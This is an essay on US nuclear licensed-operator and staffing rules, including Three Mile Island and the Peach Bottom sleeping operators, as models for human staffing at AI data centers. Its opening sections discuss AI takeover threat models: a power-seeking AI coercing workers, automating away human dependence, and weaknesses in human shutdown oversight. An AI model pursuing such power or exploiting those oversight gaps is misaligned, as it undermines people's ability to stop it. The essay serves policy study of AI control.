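# Licensed-Operator and Minimum-Staffing Rules in Nuclear Power and Aviation as Models for AI Infrastructure

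## Why require people at AI facilities

Artificial intelligence (AI) models are software, but the software runs on physical equipment. Companies train and operate the most advanced models in data centers, large buildings full of specialized chips that draw a great deal of electric power and need heavy cooling. One company dominates the supply of those chips, another dominates their manufacture in chip factories, or fabs, and the fabs in turn rely on parts from still other firms, as *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) describes. People keep all of this going. A commentary in Fortune (2026) lists electricians, utility crews and heating and cooling technicians among the workers on whose constant labor data centers and power grids depend. (The same piece promotes "physical AI" for maintenance work, so the list may get shorter.)

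Some other industries have staffing rules, which legally require a stated number of qualified people to be on duty before a facility or vehicle may operate. US nuclear reactors must have operators at the controls who are individually licensed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and airliners must have two pilots. US air traffic control towers have staffing policies for the night shift. A staffing rule at data centers, chip fabs and power plants might preserve people's ability to shut AI systems down, but it might also decay into paying people merely to be present.

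### The argument from dependence

The case for keeping people at these sites rests on the claim that an AI system cannot yet do without them. A post on the blog of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, argues that people run the grid that powers data centers and make replacements for its countless parts when they break. The chips last about five to seven years, and making new ones takes one of the most complicated supply chains in existence. Each step depends on a few key firms, and much of the know-how is held by engineers who could learn it only through apprenticeship and experience. An AI system that killed these people would lose the power and new chips it needs to keep running.

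Before an AI system with long-term goals could do without the people who run its infrastructure, it would have to make sure it could do their jobs, and it could be sure only by trying. People would notice a machine teaching itself to make semiconductors or run a power grid far more easily than they would notice one hiding its aims. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* similarly argues that an AI system building an ordinary robotic workforce would do so in plain sight, and that its few data centers would stay exposed to airstrikes, sabotage and power cuts until it had finished.

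So the dependence gives people time and shutdown leverage, which is the practical ability to stop an AI system by acting on its equipment or refusing work it needs. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) ties control over AI to the ability to provide power, cooling, connectivity and operational control. The paper is about countries, but the same point applies to the workers on a night shift.

This leverage varies greatly from one site to another. Many computer rooms have an emergency power-off control that lets one person immediately cut power to the machines in all or part of the room. If workers walked out of every chip fab in the world, the machines already installed could keep running for years, based on AI Impacts' figure for the life of a chip. A rule that keeps people in fabs would therefore be nearly useless in an emergency, though it would protect a slower form of leverage over a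 system that has to grow or last.

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American research institute RAND, was skeptical that AI could cause human extinction when he came to the dependence argument. He and two colleagues studied how an AI system might wipe out humanity through nuclear war, pathogens or climate change, and found that it would be very hard but not impossible. He explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the system would have to set out to cause extinction, control the key physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding its actions, and be able to keep running without human support. The team concluded that the attempt would fail if any of these four were missing. This finding applies only to extinction, and an AI system could do enormous damage or take control of a country without coming close to that.

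Automation would gradually end AI systems' dependence on people. Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) observes that a misaligned system, one whose goals conflict with those of people, would find automated factories, labs and electrical grids much easier to control than ones that need human input and labor. People disagree sharply about how soon the AI industry could run without human workers. Ajeya Cotra's *Self-sufficient AI* (2026) describes the endpoint as an AI population that could survive and grow indefinitely without humans. Cotra, who works at METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, thinks this is more likely than not within ten years. She expects AI companies and chip factories to race to automate their own work as soon as the systems can do it, and she doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay the AI industry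 by more than a couple of years.

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, sees less than a 10 percent chance of reaching the same milestone within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, and he sees a 10 or 20 percent chance that it never happens. In their debate in *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Lee and Cotra disagree mostly about robots and unwritten knowledge. Lee points to sidewalk delivery robots that worked well when he saw them six years earlier but still are not everywhere. He expects cheap specialized machines to take over 95 to 99 percent of a job while a person does the rest. He also suspects that if the whole semiconductor workforce vanished, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs from textbooks. Cotra answers that companies will train AI systems on that unwritten knowledge because doing so is profitable, and that more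 capable systems will work out the rest by trial and error.

This disagreement affects whether a staffing rule is worth having. If Lee is right, people will work in these buildings for decades whatever the law requires, and a rule would matter mainly for what it enabled them to do. Under Cotra's forecast, companies would have strong commercial reasons to run the buildings without people within about ten years, and the rule would have to prevent them from doing so.

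### Objections

The argument's main limit, as Cotra acknowledges, is that an AI system might take and keep control of the world while still depending on people for key physical jobs, because it could manipulate or coerce some of them into doing the work. The AI Impacts post responds that winning over everyone with the relevant skills, who are spread across the world, would be much harder than winning over a small chosen group.

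That reply holds only while the group is large. Cotra guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them, and Lee did not dispute this. Once that number falls to thousands or hundreds, Cotra says, a small number of coerced people or willing defectors becomes a serious part of the threat. A staffing rule that kept a few hundred people in a few buildings would leave the world in roughly that position, unless those people could do more than be present.

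A reader's comment under the AI Impacts post agrees that a power-seeking AI system would obviously need a world hospitable to humans for more than zero days, but says the interesting question is how many. The commenter argues that the post misses partial workarounds and overstates the obstacles because it never looks at the problem from the AI system's side. This criticism seems fair, since the post shows that killing everyone tomorrow would be self-defeating but doesn't estimate how much time people have.

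People may also come to depend on AI. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) warned that AI systems may become as central to daily life as the internet, with no simple off-switch. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that unplugging a dangerous system may not be simple, partly because a shutdown might disrupt civilization itself if AI is built into power grids, communication networks and the financial system. This may be the most serious objection to relying on a technician to cut the power, because she could be able to stop the system and still have good reasons to leave it running.

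On-site staff can shut down an AI system running in their facility, but not a copy that has moved elsewhere. According to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), shutting down AI systems is technically fairly straightforward if they stay inside data centers. The same paper treats finding the hardware on which a rogue system is running as a separate task. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* notes that AI relies unusually heavily on physical infrastructure, but that this reliance would shrink if capable systems came to need fewer resources.

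### Proposals so far

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a proposal for a licensed-operator rule for data centers, though a few ideas come close. People on AI-risk forums have suggested designing data centers that cannot run without human intervention, but with little detail about who the humans would be or what they would do. A reader of Lee's newsletter, Understanding AI, suggested banning robots that can do the physical jobs only people can do now: "Let's just make sure the computers still need us to maintain them." Such a ban would keep human workers necessary, but it would not ensure that they could tell if something was wrong.

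Legislators have mostly approached the subject in other ways. A US bill summarized in *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026) would make union labor a condition of building or upgrading AI data centers, in order to create union jobs. The European Union's AI Act, in an article quoted in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, requires that high-risk AI systems be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. A company could meet that design requirement without having anyone on site.

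### Labor, detection and stopping

A person on duty at an AI facility can supply labor that the system needs, detect trouble, and stop the system. The argument that AI systems depend on human labor tends to conflate these three functions, but a law can secure any one of them without securing the others. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish the last two in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* when they ask whether people can recognize dangerous processes and also act while intervention can still work.

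In the debate with Lee, Cotra imagines people doing unskilled physical work while wearing head-mounted cameras and earpieces through which an AI system directs them. Lee thinks such a society would become possible a decade or more before robots could replace people entirely, though he hopes nobody would tolerate it. These workers would satisfy any rule that required only a minimum number of people, and the system would need their labor. But they would see only the task in front of them and would rely on the system to tell them what it was for.

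A staffing rule can also provide detection without the ability to intervene. Suppose a law requires an analyst in a monitoring room to read alerts about a model's behavior, and at three in the morning she sees something badly wrong. If she is only allowed to report it to an office that opens at nine, and the breakers are in another state, she cannot shut the model down.

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to build the capability to "promptly enact a full shutdown" before they began training certain large models. A guard posted beside an emergency power off button might largely satisfy such a duty. He could cut the room's power in a second, but he couldn't tell by looking at the racks, cables and fans whether a model was doing something terrible or answering homework questions. He would press the button only if someone phoned him and he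 believed the caller.

### Presence and the five-part test

The greatest threat to any staffing rule is *nominal presence*, in which a facility has the required number of people but they do not watch, understand or act. The guard who waits for a phone call is close to this. Nominal presence can come from laziness, but the workers with earpieces may be diligent and still have jobs that give them nothing to understand.

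Two well-studied human tendencies push even conscientious people toward being present in name only. *Automation complacency* is poor monitoring of an automated system because it has usually worked. Someone who has found a machine right a thousand times will check the next reading less carefully, usually without consequence. *Vigilance decrement* is the decline in people's ability to detect rare signals the longer they keep watch, and it affects even those who distrust the machine. An AI facility that runs well would encourage both, since trouble would be rare and shifts would be long and dull.

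A staffing rule therefore needs a harder test than a headcount. The same five questions apply to a reactor control room, a cockpit, a control tower or a data center at the moment when somebody ought to have stepped in:

1. Was the person there, close enough to the controls or the equipment to matter?
2. Was the person awake, and alert enough to notice a change?
3. Was the person informed, with instruments that showed the trouble and the training to recognize it?
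4. Was the person able to act, with a control that worked, enough time to use it and no lock or software in the way?
5. Was the person willing to act, knowing what a shutdown would cost and who would have to answer for it?

The rule fails if the answer to any of the five questions is "no", regardless of what the duty roster shows. Labor requires a "yes" only to the first two. Detection also requires the third, and stopping a system on one's own judgment requires all five. An inspector can check the first by visiting the room. The last is the hardest to write into law. The usual attempt is *stop authority*, the recognized right of a person on duty to halt operation without first asking permission, but a company can grant that right in a manual and still punish an employee for using it.

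## The licensed reactor operator

The US staffing rule for reactors took its present form after the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, which happened while the staff were at their posts. At about 4 a.m. on March 28, 1979, pumps supplying water to the steam generators failed at Unit 2. The steam generators carry heat away from the reactor core. The turbine and then the reactor shut down automatically, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident*. The core was damaged afterwards, because radioactive material in the fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops.

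### What the operators misread

Pressure immediately rose in the primary system, the loop of water that cools the core. A relief valve opened to lower the pressure and then stuck open, but instruments in the control room indicated that it was closed. Cooling water poured out of the valve as steam. Alarms rang and warning lights flashed, but the operators did not realize that they were losing coolant.

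They also had no gauge to show whether water covered the core. In normal operation water always filled the reactor vessel, so nobody had needed one. The operators relied on the water level in the pressurizer, a tank that controls the system's pressure, and assumed that a high level there meant the core was covered. When emergency cooling water threatened to fill the pressurizer completely, which operators try to avoid, they cut back the flow. They also turned off the main coolant pumps, which had begun to vibrate. The water in the vessel dropped, and the core overheated and partly melted. The release of radioactivity was small and had no detectable effect on anyone's health.

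The operators were only one of the causes. The NRC listed six possible human, design and mechanical failures in a supplement to a bulletin of April 1, 1979. One was that the valves on both backup water lines to the steam generators were closed when the main pumps failed.

On the five-part test, the crew were present, awake, and able and willing to act. They failed only the third question, because they did not know what was happening to the water. Their ability to act then became part of the problem, because they throttled emergency cooling that was already running. Extra staff would have helped only if one of them had read the instruments differently.

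### The 1983 rule and its numbers

Before the accident, NRC rules required one licensed person at the controls and a senior operator either at the plant or readily available on call. A senior operator is licensed to direct other operators as well as to work the controls. On July 11, 1983, after several studies by the agency, the industry and others, the NRC published a rule that set a minimum number of operators and senior operators for every shift, according to the NRC's *Interim Staff Guidance Augmenting NUREG-1791* (2026). Plants had until January 1, 1984, to comply.

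10 CFR 50.54(m) sets minimum staffing for licensed operators and is a condition of every operating license for a conventional power reactor. The minimums depend on how many reactors, or units, a site has, how many of them are operating and how many control rooms they use. The table below gives the current minimums from the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. In each cell, the first figure is the number of senior operators and the second is the number of operators.

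| Units operating | 1 unit, 1 control room | 2 units, 1 control room | 2 units, 2 control rooms | 3 units, 2 control rooms | 3 units, 3 control rooms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 + 1 | 1 + 2 | 1 + 2 | 1 + 3 | 1 + 3 |
| One | 2 + 2 | 2 + 3 | 2 + 3 | 2 + 4 | 2 + 4 |
| Two | – | 2 + 3 | 3 + 4 | 3 + 5* | 3 + 5 |
| Three | – | – | – | 3 + 5 | 4 + 6 |

*Two senior operators and four operators are enough if the two operating units share a control room.

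A site with one operating reactor needs four licensed people on each shift. A reactor counts as operating unless it is in cold shutdown or refueling, when the site still needs two. The NRC's standard for reviewing large plants calls for enough licensed staff to fill five shift rotations, which comes to at least twenty people for a single reactor.

The table also requires fewer people when control is centralized. Two running reactors need eight licensed people if they are on separate sites, seven if they share a site but have their own control rooms, and five if they share a control room. The rule therefore allowed fewer people per reactor long before anyone proposed running reactors remotely. The table is designed for large water-cooled reactors, and companies can apply for exemptions from it. In 2026 the NRC also created a separate route that lets builders of new reactors propose their own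 staffing numbers.

Of the four people at a single running reactor, a senior operator must be in the control room at all times, and a second licensed person must be at the controls. The other two may be elsewhere on the site. Whenever any unit contains fuel, the site must also have a senior operator assigned responsibility for the whole plant.

Other paragraphs of § 50.54 give the person at the controls power over colleagues. Only licensed people may work the controls, except for supervised trainees and some supervised fuel handling. Nobody may operate other equipment that can affect the reactor's power without the knowledge and consent of the licensed person at the controls. A maintenance crew may therefore have to ask before opening a valve, even with a good reason to open it, and the operator can refuse.

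The staffing paragraphs mostly regulate where people are. They guard against distraction only when workers load or move fuel in the core. A senior operator must then directly supervise the work, and the company may not give that person any other duties. No comparable rule applies on an ordinary night shift, and operators at the Peach Bottom plant, also in Pennsylvania, later slept on duty.

### Getting and keeping a license

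The NRC licenses each operator individually under Part 55 of its regulations, set out in the eCFR's *Operators' Licenses* (1987). Before an applicant can take the exam, an employer must certify that the applicant has completed its training and that it needs another operator. During training, the applicant must make at least five significant changes to the controls that affect the reactor's power, either at the plant or on a simulator of it.

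A physician must also examine the applicant. The NRC will refuse a license if the person's health might cause errors that endanger the public, though it can sometimes grant a license with conditions.

The written examination samples 14 topics, including reactor theory, instruments, safety systems and emergency procedures. The exam for a senior license adds seven more, including the limits in the plant's license, the reasons for those limits, and how to choose the right procedure in an emergency. The NRC's *FAQs for New Reactor Operator Licensing* explains that examiners keep the test close to the job by covering a representative sample of the knowledge and abilities operators need, as identified by an analysis of the tasks they perform on a particular design.

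Applicants then take an operating test, which combines a walk through the plant with exercises that usually take place on a simulator. They must recognize and respond to alarms, explain what instrument readings mean, run the cooling and emergency systems, and work as part of a control room team. The company may write and grade the written examination if the NRC approves the questions. It may also draft the operating test but may not grade it. An applicant who fails can reapply after two months. The wait is six months after a second failure and two years after each later one.

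The license lasts six years and covers one named facility. To keep it active, an operator at a power reactor must work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts each calendar quarter. A shift counts only if the operator fills a position that requires a license and carries out its duties. An operator who falls short must work 40 hours under the direction of a licensed colleague, including a full tour of the plant and the handovers between shifts, before returning to duty.

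Operators also requalify continuously, in cycles of no more than two years. They take a comprehensive written examination in each cycle, an operating test every year and a medical examination every two years. The standard program has them practice, every year, a plant shutdown, a loss of electrical power and a loss of coolant, the accident that the crew at Three Mile Island failed to recognize. Every two years they practice a reactor trip, a failed nuclear instrument, control rods that will not move and a malfunction in an automatic control system. (The NRC may approve a different program if a company bases it on its own analysis of the job.)

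Most of these events are rare at a real plant, so operators see them in the simulator. Its value depends on how closely it behaves like the plant, so companies must test it throughout its life and correct any discrepancies. This is a demanding and expensive way to keep people competent at work they may never have to do. It also assumes that engineers understand the main ways a reactor can go wrong well enough to program them into the simulator.

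### Who can stop the reactor

A trip is a rapid shutdown of the reactor that either automatic equipment or a person can start. Neither § 50.54 nor Part 55 explicitly gives an operator the right to trip a reactor without asking permission. Under the federal rules, that authority follows from several requirements taken together. Only licensed people may work the controls, one of them must always be present there, and each has passed a test on using the controls in emergencies. The rules don't require an operator to wait for approval from a plant manager or the NRC before a shutdown. Each plant's operating procedures specify when to trip the reactor, and operators must know those procedures for their examinations.

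Section 50.54 is much more explicit about emergencies in which the safe action would break a rule. A company may depart from its license conditions, or from the technical specifications that set the plant's operating limits, if the action is needed immediately to protect public health and safety and no adequate action within the rules is immediately apparent. A senior operator must approve the departure beforehand.

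The departure requires at least a senior operator's approval, so no executive without a license can authorize it alone. The senior operator in the control room can authorize it at any hour without calling anyone. The NRC has in effect decided in advance whose judgment is good enough when there is no time to consult, and it requires someone with that qualification to be in the control room whenever the reactor is running.

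A separate paragraph allows departures in a national security emergency to meet objectives that the national command authority has designated through the NRC. The requirement for a senior operator's approval does not apply to these departures. A government that came to depend on particular AI systems might well want a similar exception to any shutdown rule, and it could use the exception to keep a system running as easily as to stop it.

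### The layers around the operator

Automatic equipment often acts before any person could. It acts when a measurement reaches a preset value, called a setpoint. The relief valve at Three Mile Island opened when the pressure reached 2,255 pounds per square inch, 100 above normal. Engineers can debate the right setpoint for months beforehand, so the operator doesn't have to defend the decision in the middle of the night while the plant is losing money.

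The rules treat some manual shutdowns the same way. Plants that use the NRC's newer earthquake criteria must shut down after an earthquake that meets those criteria. Before restarting, the company must demonstrate to the NRC that the equipment needed for safe operation has suffered no functional damage. The burden of proof therefore falls on whoever wants to restart the reactor, not on the operator who shut it down.

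Written procedures guide the crew through situations that automatic devices cannot resolve. Under the standard requalification program, operators regularly review all the abnormal and emergency procedures, and part of a senior operator's skill is working out which one applies. But a crew that misunderstands the plant's condition may carefully follow the wrong procedure.

The shift technical advisor is meant to help with that problem by bringing engineering knowledge and the ability to assess accidents to a crew that may be busy with pumps and alarms. In a 1985 policy statement, the NRC stressed the need for this expertise on every shift and let companies supply it through either a dedicated advisor or a senior operator who fills both roles. Combining the roles is cheaper but loses some of the benefit of having someone stand back from the controls. The NRC's training rule, as reproduced by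 FindLaw, also covers the advisor, along with electricians, mechanics, instrument technicians and unlicensed operators.

The NRC also has resident inspectors, who are separate from the shift crew. The program began in 1977, and after the accident the NRC expanded it to at least two inspectors per plant. They live nearby, work only at that plant and check daily whether the company is following the rules. The NRC also set up an operations center, staffed around the clock, which plants must notify immediately of significant events. The industry created its own policing body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Other reforms improved control room instruments and plants' ability to shut down automatically, and introduced fitness-for-duty programs against alcohol and drug abuse.

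The human operator is one of several safety layers, which can interfere with one another. At Three Mile Island the automatic shutdown worked, but a valve failed, and a misleading instrument reading led the crew to reduce the emergency cooling. The reforms that followed tried to fix all of these failures at once. A law that copied only the staffing table to another industry would omit most of what makes a reactor operator useful.

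### Answering to the state and the employer

The license also changes the operator's legal position. It belongs to a named person, who cannot transfer it. The eCFR lists the grounds on which the NRC may revoke or suspend it, including false statements, willful violations, illegal drugs and any conduct the agency judges hazardous to safe operation. The NRC can also seek an injunction or a civil penalty in court, and many of the rules carry criminal penalties for willful violations.

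This bears on the fifth question, whether the person on duty is willing to act. An operator whose manager wants something the license forbids can reply that the operator would personally face the consequences and that the manager cannot waive them. But the same exposure could make a cautious operator keep following the written procedure when an emergency called for departing from it, which may be one reason § 50.54 describes permitted departures so carefully.

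The employer still has considerable power over the operator. A license expires when the operator leaves the company or when the company decides that the operator no longer needs one. The company cannot issue a license, but it can end one without accusing the holder of anything. If an operator shuts down a reactor over a manager's objections, the federal license is evidence that the operator is competent to make that decision, but it does not by itself protect the operator's job.

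## Sleeping operators at Peach Bottom

Peach Bottom is a nuclear plant in York County, Pennsylvania, where two reactors, Units 2 and 3, share a control room. The Philadelphia Electric Company ran it in the 1980s. On March 24, 1987, the NRC's regional office received a tip that operators were sleeping on duty. A week later the agency ordered the plant to shut down.

### From tip to shutdown

The day after the tip, the regional office put its own inspectors in the control room almost around the clock. Operators who can see an inspector will probably stay awake, though, and interviews settled the matter. Stello (1987), in *OI and Region I Cooperation on Peach Bottom*, praised an investigator who had worked through the weekend and established that there was an immediate danger to health and safety. Victor Stello, the NRC's executive director for operations, issued the shutdown order on March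 31. The company had 36 hours to shut down Unit 3. Unit 2 was already down for refueling.

The NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987) sets out the findings to that point. For at least five months, one or more of the control room staff had periodically slept or otherwise neglected their duties on various shifts, particularly between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m. Those involved included operators, senior operators and shift supervisors. Managers at shift level and above either knew about this and condoned it or should have known.

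An NRC official later testified that a shift superintendent and three of the four reactor operators had once dozed at the same time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million*. The Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* reports the testimony slightly differently, saying that three of the four people running the plant slept at once on at least two occasions. Another time, several operators huddled around a personal computer playing video games. Stello (1988), in *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company*, told the commissioners that operators had also left the control room area unattended at times.

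The NRC had seen warning signs and acted on them, but operators continued to sleep on duty. In June 1985 an NRC inspector saw an operator who was apparently asleep, according to the agency's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988), and the NRC held an enforcement conference eleven days later. In June 1986 it criticized a complacent attitude toward procedures and proposed a fine for a series of operator errors, the company's fourth civil penalty involving mistakes by staff. Stello's office also wrote to the company's chairman.

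### Penalties and restart

In August 1988 the NRC proposed to fine the company $1.25 million, the largest fine in the agency's history. The previous record was $900,000, for a temporary loss of cooling water at a plant in Ohio. The NRC also proposed fines of $500 to $1,000 for 33 current and former operators, its first civil penalties against individual operators. Lochbaum (2018) adds in *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers*, an article for the Union of Concerned Scientists, that the plant had 36 licensed operators and that the other three received citations without fines.

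The NRC's staff seriously considered revoking licenses. The company had already removed the shift superintendents from licensed duties, which automatically ended their licenses. The staff let the remaining operators keep theirs, partly because they had been through retraining and had mostly admitted responsibility when they could have blamed their managers. They were also experienced, and the staff thought keeping some of them would make the reactors safer. The staff considered corporate management's failures the primary cause.

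The shutdown cost the company far more than the fine. The Los Angeles Times put the total at about $250 million, including plant modifications, replacement power and the company's share of the fine.

Philadelphia Electric submitted its first recovery plan in August 1987. NRC staff objected that the plan did not address the company's inability to find its own problems. The company blamed poor leadership at the plant, a failure to train replacement operators in time, and slow reactions at headquarters. It also blamed a culture left over from fossil-fuel plants and from the years before Three Mile Island.

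Most of the changes that followed were to management. The chairman and the president retired. The company created a separate nuclear organization, put a vice president at the plant and increased management positions there from 23 to 54. Only three of the 16 most senior line managers came from within Peach Bottom. Each of the six crews got a shift manager with an engineering degree, who represented the plant manager and had authority over everyone's work on the shift.

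Other changes dealt more directly with sleep. The company changed the shift rotation so that people moved to later shifts instead of earlier ones, and it replaced the control room's high-backed chairs with less comfortable seats. A daytime group took over some of the operators' paperwork. The NRC added limits on working hours to the plant's licenses, years before it adopted fatigue limits for the industry.

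In April 1989 the commissioners voted 3 to 0 to let the plant restart. One commissioner was abroad, and another abstained because he had once served on the company's board. Of the 39 control room operators then at the plant, 24 had worked there when it shut down. According to Lochbaum, Unit 2 stayed shut down until May and Unit 3 until December.

Commissioner James Curtiss had visited a few weeks before the vote. A memo filed with Stello's paper records his worry that four of the six shift managers were due to transfer within six to ten months, barely long enough to get both reactors running. The company replied that it was training replacements. His concern seems reasonable, because the shift managers were the main safeguard against crews returning to old habits, and new managers would need time to get to know their crews.

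### Why the staffing rule missed it

The company concluded that its shift coverage had met safety requirements throughout. The duty roster probably complied with the NRC's staffing table, but it could not show when people had left the control room or whether those who stayed were awake. A sleeping operator fails the second question of the five-part test and cannot use the training, instruments and authority that the NRC requires.

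Staffing rules require several people so that one can notice what another misses. That works only if they are unlikely to fail together. The Peach Bottom crews worked the same night hours in the same room, so whatever put one operator to sleep was likely to affect the others. Their supervisors tolerated sleeping and sometimes slept too, which gave operators little reason to think they should stay awake.

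Meeting the minimum may even have made matters worse. The company had enough licensed operators to fill the shifts but too few in reserve, so many worked extensive overtime. They complained about the effect on their families and saw little chance of getting off shift work. A company can meet a minimum staffing rule by having its existing operators work longer hours, which makes them more tired.

The NRC had also circulated written guidance in 1981, and repeated it in 1985, that operators must be alert and that control rooms should ban games, radios and reading unrelated to the job. But at night, only the shift supervisors could enforce it. The company's quality assurance program was meant to catch such failures independently but did not identify the problem. The NRC had inspectors based at the plant but learned how widespread the sleeping was only after the tip. The NRC did not identify the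 source of the tip in its notice, so it is unclear whether it came from an employee or an outsider.

### The inspector who nearly slept

In May 1987 Philadelphia Electric told the NRC that one of the agency's inspectors had reportedly slept in the control room. The company's investigators had heard this secondhand from a shift technical advisor, who asked why they were not investigating other people who slept there.

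Two inspectors were watching the crew on the night of March 29–30. The reactor operator at Unit 3 told NRC investigators that one of the inspectors sat beside the control panel at about 2 a.m. with his eyes closed and his chin on his chest. The operator started talking to him, and the inspector stood up, stretched and left. An hour or two later the same thing happened. The operator could not say whether the inspector had been asleep. A shift supervisor had also seen him leaning back with his chin on his chest, and another supervisor said both inspectors had trouble staying awake.

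The inspector denied that he had slept. He said he became tired at around 5 a.m. and that his slouch and heavy eyes might have misled people. At about 5:30 he went to the resident inspectors' office to revive himself, as his instructions allowed. The investigators found the allegation unsubstantiated. They accepted that he had been "in danger of inadvertently falling asleep" but concluded that he had followed his instructions. According to the control room's access log, neither inspector was in the room for 27 minutes after 2:21 a.m. The inspector said they had gone to lunch together, and their instructions permitted short gaps.

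That finding is fair on the evidence, though the operator and the inspector disagreed about when the inspector became drowsy, and nobody could prove either account. Even by his own account, the inspector could barely stay awake, though he had been sent to check whether operators were awake and knew how it would look if he dozed. Unlike the operators, he also had permission to leave when he was tired and a partner assigned partly to relieve him.

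### The sleeping guards of 2007

Twenty years later, guards slept at the same plant, which now belonged to the energy company Exelon. In March 2007 a former manager at Wackenhut, the company that supplied the guards, wrote to the NRC that exhausted guards were taking naps of ten minutes or more. When supervisors checked by radio, colleagues woke the sleepers in time to answer. He suggested covert cameras, including where guards waited between patrols.

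The NRC's inspector general later found that the regional office had asked Exelon to investigate but had not passed on the details about the radio checks or the waiting areas. Exelon's investigators interviewed five managers and nine guards, none of them from the team later found sleeping, and never visited the waiting room. Exelon reported that it could not substantiate the concerns and listed its radio checks among the measures that kept guards alert. The NRC made one phone call to clarify how the checks worked and closed the case in August.

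In September a television reporter told the NRC that he had a video. A guard had filmed ten colleagues inattentive in a waiting room on four occasions, during day and night shifts. The room was locked, so supervisors could not enter unannounced, and a file cabinet blocked the view from outside. Lochbaum writes that the guard had told security managers about his recordings in June and that they had ordered him to stop filming.

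Klein (2008), in *Statement of NRC Chairman Dale E. Klein at Peach Bottom*, admitted, "The NRC missed it. The plant missed it." He added that the agency received 500 to 600 allegations a year and that only about one in ten was serious enough to lead to enforcement.

The inspector general found that the regional office should not have referred complaints about Exelon's management to Exelon. The NRC's own *Review Team Findings with Respect to Inattentive Security Officers at Peach Bottom* (2008), however, concluded that the office had followed its procedures on two of the three concerns but should have examined Exelon's reply on the third more thoroughly. The reviewers reasonably doubted that a closer examination would have changed the outcome, since guards continued to deny knowing about the sleeping even when a special NRC team questioned them after the video came out. But the former manager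 had suggested cameras because he expected guards to keep quiet.

This time the NRC left the reactors running. Exelon agreed to round-the-clock supervision of its guards and, according to World Nuclear News' *NRC responds to plant security violations*, replaced Wackenhut's guards with its own at all ten of its nuclear plants. In January 2009 the NRC proposed a fine of $65,000. (Lochbaum says there was no fine, but Good Jobs First's database of corporate penalties lists it.) In *Peter Stockton's Comments to NRC's Regulatory Information Conference Seminar*, the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight called the fine no deterrent for a company that made $2.7 billion in 2008. Stockton calculated that the maximum fine was about $23 million.

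The NRC had some reason to treat the two cases so differently, although Lochbaum thinks they were essentially the same and that it had no good reason. The guards on the video were in reserve, and the NRC maintained that the plant's other security measures had kept it adequately protected. An operator asleep at the controls of a running reactor is a more immediate danger. Wackenhut guards also slept at Turkey Point, a plant in Florida, and the NRC proposed a $130,000 fine for it in 2008.

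### How far enforcement worked

The 1987 case also supports a more favorable view of staffing rules, because the threat of closure gives employers a strong reason to follow them. Within a week of a tip, the NRC had questioned witnesses and ordered a large power plant to close, although nobody had been hurt and no equipment had failed. The agency needed only to conclude that it no longer had reasonable assurance of safe operation, not to prove that a sleeping operator had caused an accident. The company then had to persuade the NRC to let it restart the plant.

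But that week is counted from the tip. The sleeping had been going on for at least five months, and an NRC inspector had seen an apparently sleeping operator 21 months earlier. The contrast with 2007 suggests that the agency's speed depended on how it chose to investigate. It had its own people in the control room the next day in 1987, whereas in 2007 it waited a month and then wrote to the company.

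The power to close a site would matter just as much for an AI staffing rule. If a regulator could only fine a data center for sleeping staff, the owner might treat the fines as a running cost. The threat of closure would be much stronger, but only if the regulator was willing to interrupt the data center's work. Philadelphia Electric could buy replacement power while its reactors stood idle, but the customers of a large AI system might have no such substitute.

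## Fitness-for-duty and insider vetting in nuclear plants

The threat of closure helps only after someone discovers a problem. The NRC uses two other sets of rules to make the people on shift more reliable. Its fitness-for-duty rules, in Part 26 of its regulations, cover drugs, alcohol and fatigue. Section 73.56 covers unescorted access, which is permission to enter a plant's protected areas alone. According to the NRC's *Fitness for Duty* page, the agency published the first fitness-for-duty requirements in 1989, two years after it shut down Peach Bottom.

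### Drug tests and watchful colleagues

Plants test workers for drugs and alcohol before granting access, at random, after certain events, and whenever someone has cause for suspicion. The random testing rate is 50 percent a year, or about one test for every two workers. If a plant draws names throughout the year and can draw the same name twice, a worker has about a 61 percent chance of going a year without a random test.

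Plants also rely on behavioral observation. Everyone in the program learns to notice declining performance, signs of impairment and changes in behavior, and the company must immediately take anyone who appears impaired off duty, whatever the cause. Observation can catch problems that a drug test would miss, such as exhaustion or a family crisis. But it depends on colleagues being willing to report one another, and supervisors at Peach Bottom tolerated the behavior they saw.

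According to draft figures in the NRC's *Fitness for Duty Programs* (2023), plants caught 264 people trying to cheat on a drug test in 2022, down from 305 in 2017. Cheating includes refusing to give a sample, adulterating it or submitting someone else's. These attempts made up 29.6 percent of all drug-testing violations, which implies about 890 violations. Contractors and vendors made almost 94 percent of the attempts, and plants caught about three quarters of them at the test required before access. The penalty for cheating is permanent denial of unescorted access.

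Testing before access therefore keeps out many people who would otherwise work inside. But the figures count only people caught cheating, so the decline since 2017 could mean that fewer people cheated or that more of them went undetected. Outsiders have little other evidence. Companies send the NRC their results every year, but the agency's *Performance Reports* page lists annual summaries only up to 2015.

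### Limits on hours

The fatigue rules apply to people whose mistakes could have immediate consequences, mainly operators, maintenance workers and guards. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Protecting Against Fatigued Nuclear Plant Workers* explains why the rules leave out most engineers. A tired engineer may get a calculation wrong, but a second engineer must check it and a third person must approve it.

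For those it covers, eCFR's *§ 26.205 Work hours* sets these limits:

- no more than 16 hours of work in any 24 hours
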